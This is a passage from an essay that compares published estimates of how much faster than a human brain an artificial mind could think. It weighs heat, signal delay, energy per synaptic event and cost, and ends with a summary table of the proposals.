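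Another commenter doubted that so many machines would help, because each neuron has so many connections. If every machine needed data from most of the brain at every step, adding machines would soon add more traffic than useful work. The first commenter replied that nerve signals are slow and have to cross the space between cubes, so each machine could pass them to its neighbours.

That helps, but smaller cubes still need more communication relative to their arithmetic. Cutting a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres into a million cubes makes each one a millimetre wide, with a millionth of the brain's volume but a ten-thousandth of its surface area. If communication is proportional to surface area, each machine's communication falls by a hundred times less than its arithmetic.

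Each cube would hold about 86,000 neurons, slightly more than the standard square-millimetre test network. To reach S = 500,000, every machine would have to run its cube 25,000 times faster than neuroAIx runs that network. Each machine could also be no more than 3 millimetres wide, or signals in the fastest axons would arrive late.

An older forum post proposed hardware better suited to the job, a brain made of 10¹⁴ memristors (components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them). It would run about a million times faster than a living brain and use roughly a megawatt. The post estimated that traffic between brain regions would rise from about 100 gigabits per second in a living brain to many petabits per second. At 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, sending 100 petabits per second across ten centimetres would take 100 kilowatts, which fits within the megawatt.

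The whole machine would need to be 10 to 20 times more energy-efficient than the brain. This is ambitious, but the machine would still use more energy per synaptic event than Cannell's minimum. If it were flat and had ordinary cooling, heat and signal delay would limit it to about S = 380,000.

### What a clock rate leaves out

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that even a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain at the same clock rate, because the brain already needs very few steps for each thought and a cleverer design couldn't eliminate many of them. At 1 GHz, that artificial brain would itself run a million times faster than a person, so the argument doesn't limit S.

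Cannell thinks the brain runs slowly to save energy. Even at the brain's very low voltage, transistors could switch about a thousand times faster than neurons. But with a fixed power supply, a machine can have either a large memory that it reads slowly or a small one that it reads quickly. A brain that ran 1,000 times faster on the same 10 watts could use only about a thousandth as much memory. Cannell considers the large memory more valuable, because a learning machine needs to store its experience. A machine supplied with megawatts could have both, so the argument is more useful for explaining the brain's speed than for limiting how fast a machine could run.

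Erdil criticised the use of clock rates in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The A100, an older GPU, has a clock tick of about a nanosecond but takes at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply two matrices, and about 100 microseconds if the multiplication is large enough to use the chip efficiently. A language model with 200 of these large multiplications in sequence would take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded in early 2024 that language models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

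Much faster models have since appeared, partly because Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second applied to companies that wanted to keep their chips fully occupied. By Erdil's figures, 200 multiplications at 4.5 microseconds each would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows over 1,000 tokens per second.

A commenter on the essay suggested giving every connection in a network its own multiplier, which could make the network one to two million times faster than a brain. For 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. In the commenter's example, running a 300-millisecond human reaction a million times faster required a clock of 6 to 10 GHz.

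Erdil replied that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light could cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the brain's 1 kHz. The commenter answered that different parts of the machine could run on separate clocks and exchange results through optical links. This would let nearby circuits run quickly, but signals to the far side would take as long as before. A machine with 10¹⁴ multipliers would be about 420 metres wide, which limits S to roughly 530 when measured against the brain's fastest axons and 11,000 against typical long-range ones. Sharing each multiplier among many synapses would make the machine smaller and raise these limits.

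### Why the estimates differ

Most of these authors could agree on the speed of light and the Landauer limit and still disagree about S, because they assume very different energies per synaptic event. Yudkowsky's millionfold speedup leaves about 1 eV, Cannell's minimum is 10,000 eV, and Drexler's mug-sized device uses about 900,000 eV. The joint limit depends on the cube root of energy efficiency, so this nearly millionfold range changes S by only about a hundredfold.

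The size of the machine can matter more. Drexler's cube is one centimetre wide. The machine with a multiplier for every synapse is 42,000 times wider, so signal delay limits it to a maximum speedup 42,000 times lower.

The need to simulate more biological detail could lower all the estimates. Hanson's 10,000 cycles and the 1,000 switchings in the 2025 estimate are enough to simulate only a fairly simple neuron. If a mind depends on ion channels throughout its neurons' branches, today's technology would limit it to a few hundred times human speed.

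Some authors consider what speedup is possible, and others what speedup someone would pay for. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for Drexler's mug would cost $1,500 an hour. In that hour the machine would do 114 years of thinking, so each year of thought would cost about $13. If a mind needed 20 megawatts to run at human speed, a year of its thought would cost $17.5 million in electricity, and few owners would want to run it 1,000 times faster.

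Owners also have to decide whether to buy speed or more copies. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, points out that a single fast mind avoids the effort a group spends on communicating, but that a group may have a wider range of knowledge.

The table gives the first limit each proposal would reach, using the fastest axons throughout. The figures for ordinary cooling assume 100 W/cm² for flat machines and 200 W/cm² over the surface of a brain-sized ball.

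| Estimate | Speedup | Main assumptions | First limit to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, coffee mug | 1 million | The brain's energy use; water forced through a solid block | Heat, unless water can remove 300,000 W/cm² |
| Drexler, cubic centimetre | Over 10 million | Molecular circuits that use far less energy than the brain | Heat, at 20,000 if they use as much as the brain |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | 1 million | Brain-sized machine near the Landauer limit | Signal delay, at 1.5 million; heat, at about 10,000 with the chips of early 2025 |
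| Hanson, *Scales* | Over 1 million | 10,000 cycles of 1.5 picoseconds per neuron response | Switching, at 6,000 with a 3 GHz clock; heat and signal delay, at 140,000 with faster circuits and 20 W at human pace |
| Bostrom | 10,000 and 1 million | Fast hardware of no particular design | Depends on the machine |
| Handbook chapter, 2018 | 2 million | Brain-sized machine; signals at 200 million m/s | Heat, at about 10,000 if it uses 10 W at human pace |
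| Forum, a million machines | 500,000 times one machine | Each machine exchanges data only with its neighbours | Communication between machines |
| Forum, memristors | About 1 million | 1 W at human pace | Heat and signal delay, at 380,000 |
| *How smart could a superintelligence get?* | 10,000 | 1,000 switchings in sequence per spike; transistors of 2025 | Message delay, at 1,900 on GPUs in one rack |
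| Forum, one multiplier per connection | 1–2 million | No sharing of multipliers | Signal delay, at 530 for 10¹⁴ synapses |
| Cannell, *Brain Efficiency* | 1 million at 1 GHz | Brain-sized machine; 10 W at human pace | Heat, at about 10,000 |
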